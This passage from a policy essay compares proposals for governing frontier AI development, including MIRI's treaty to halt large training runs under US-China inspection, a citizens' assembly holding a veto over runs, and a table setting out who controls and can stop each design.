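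The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the proposed limit, by 2025. Owners would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth roughly $500,000, into a monitored facility.

A rough calculation shows why the cluster limit is so low. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 16 of them would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, which is slow enough to give inspectors a good chance of finding them. But they would pass 10²² in 18 days, so small violations would be much harder to catch.

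As with tradable permits, better algorithms would soon undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three every year. To keep up, the limit of 16 chips would have to shrink after four years to about a fifth of a chip, roughly the power of a home computer. The treaty would therefore restrict research into more efficient training too. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to avoid monitoring people's own computers.

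Any approved run would need the consent of both American and Chinese on-site inspectors, and an international technical body could pause it partway through. Neither the developer's owners nor its government could overrule these decisions. This resembles the dual veto in Bostrom's model, except that a rival state with no interest in the developer's profits holds the second veto.

Yet the treaty would leave most of capitalism intact. Shareholders would keep their companies, and developers could still sell existing models and compete over uses such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars. Investors would lose only the ability to fund frontier training, however profitable it looked.

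Requiring the two countries to agree works less well after a violation. MIRI proposes a council, initially made up of the United States and China, that would make decisions by consensus and settle disputes. If either country secretly trained a prohibited model, it could presumably block a finding against itself. To deal with this, the treaty would let countries act on their own credible evidence, first with sanctions and in extreme cases with cyberattacks or military strikes. Such strikes might work against a small country, but they could start a war if the United States and China used them against each other.

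Countries outside the treaty are another danger, but MIRI argues that they would struggle to get the chips. American companies design most of them, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for etching them. Chips also wear out, so a country cut off from new ones would gradually lose the ones it had.

MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea as a model for dealing with countries that defy the treaty, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite them. The world has survived that failure, whereas MIRI believes that a single unsafe superintelligence could kill everyone. MIRI's better argument is that advanced chips are extremely difficult to make without the existing suppliers. That difficulty could delay a defiant country considerably, but it might not stop it.

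A halt would also require governments to track chips and watch researchers, and a government could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues answer that on the present path, between one and ten people might control superintelligence, which would be a much greater threat to freedom. Their reply is strong if superintelligence is close and controllable, but if it is decades away, people would be under surveillance well before any benefit, which might never come.

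Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist. Under the treaty, the United States would lose its lead and financial markets would suffer. Millions of people now own part of Anthropic through pension and index funds, and many would lose money if it could never train a better model. MIRI suggests starting with less demanding steps, such as tracking chips and giving notice of large training runs. Governments could build the necessary technical and legal infrastructure, which MIRI's *AI governance to avoid extinction* calls an "Off Switch", before they agreed on when to use it.

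### A veto for citizens

All these designs leave the decisions to governments. In *Open Democracy* (2020), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes giving lawmaking power to assemblies of ordinary citizens chosen by lottery. A narrower version for AI could let companies build models but forbid any training run above a certain size until a citizens' assembly had accepted the risk.

Officials could draw 150 adults by lot each year and pay them for their time. The members would hear from developers, critics and government testers, then vote in secret on whether a training run could go ahead. It could not begin unless they approved it. Because members would not have to raise campaign money or seek re-election, companies would have fewer ways to influence them than they have with politicians.

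A random assembly usually reflects a clear public majority. If 60% of adults would oppose a project after hearing the evidence, the chance that most of the 150 members would oppose it is about 99%. If only 52% would oppose it, the chance falls to about two in three. Requiring 60% support before a run could start would make the assembly much less likely to approve a project most people would reject, through chance in who was selected.

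A citizens' assembly's influence depends heavily on what happens to its recommendations. An Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and about two thirds of voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "without filter", but he later rejected some, and parliament weakened others. A citizens' assembly on AI would need its veto written into law, and even then a later parliament could repeal it.

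Most citizens know little about AI, so experts would estimate the danger. The assembly would decide how much danger the public should accept, which is a value judgement. As with private audits, this works only if the experts are independent and have full access to the developer's work.

Speed and secrecy are harder to deal with. The Irish assembly discussed abortion over five weekends across several months. An AI assembly could take its time before a training run but not during an emergency, so officials would need the power to stop a run at once, and the assembly would then decide whether it could resume. Members could see the test results without seeing the model, though 150 strangers would still be more likely to leak them than a small committee.

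An American assembly would also exclude about 96% of humanity. A worldwide assembly of 150 members would include about six Americans and more than 50 people from India and China. The US government would be very unlikely to let such an assembly veto an American project.

### Which features each design changes

| Design | Control | Surplus | Funding | Rivalry | Who can stop a project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
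| National project | Government | Belongs to the state | Taxes | Ends at home only | The government running it |
| CERN model | One vote per state | Results shared publicly | Taxes | Continues without a separate ban | Member states |
| Intelsat | States, mostly weighted by use | Returns to investors | Members' investment | Limited at first | The United States with some allies |
| Forethought's project | States, weighted by equity | Investors and cooperating countries | Members' investment | Ends among members | The US majority, or founders with kill switches |
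| MIRI's halt | Owners, within strict limits | Unchanged | None for frontier training | Ends at the frontier | The United States or China |
| Citizens' veto | Owners, unless the assembly objects | Unchanged | Unchanged for approved runs | Continues between approved projects | The assembly |

The existing companies would lose something under every design, but they may resist some designs more than others. According to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have called for an international body modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, and Anthropic's head has called for enforced red lines. They risk little by saying so while no such body exists. Still, a limit that applied to everyone would let each company keep its staff, products and market position, whereas most of their leaders would lose their jobs in a merger.

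States could also adopt two of the designs in turn, first a halt and then a joint project. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for ending a halt might be a globally monitored project that could develop superintelligence cautiously. Its members would have to settle the questions that a halt postpones, including whether to allocate votes by population, equally among states or by money. If they waited until superintelligence looked safe and profitable, every country would know what its votes were worth, and agreement might be harder to reach than it is now.
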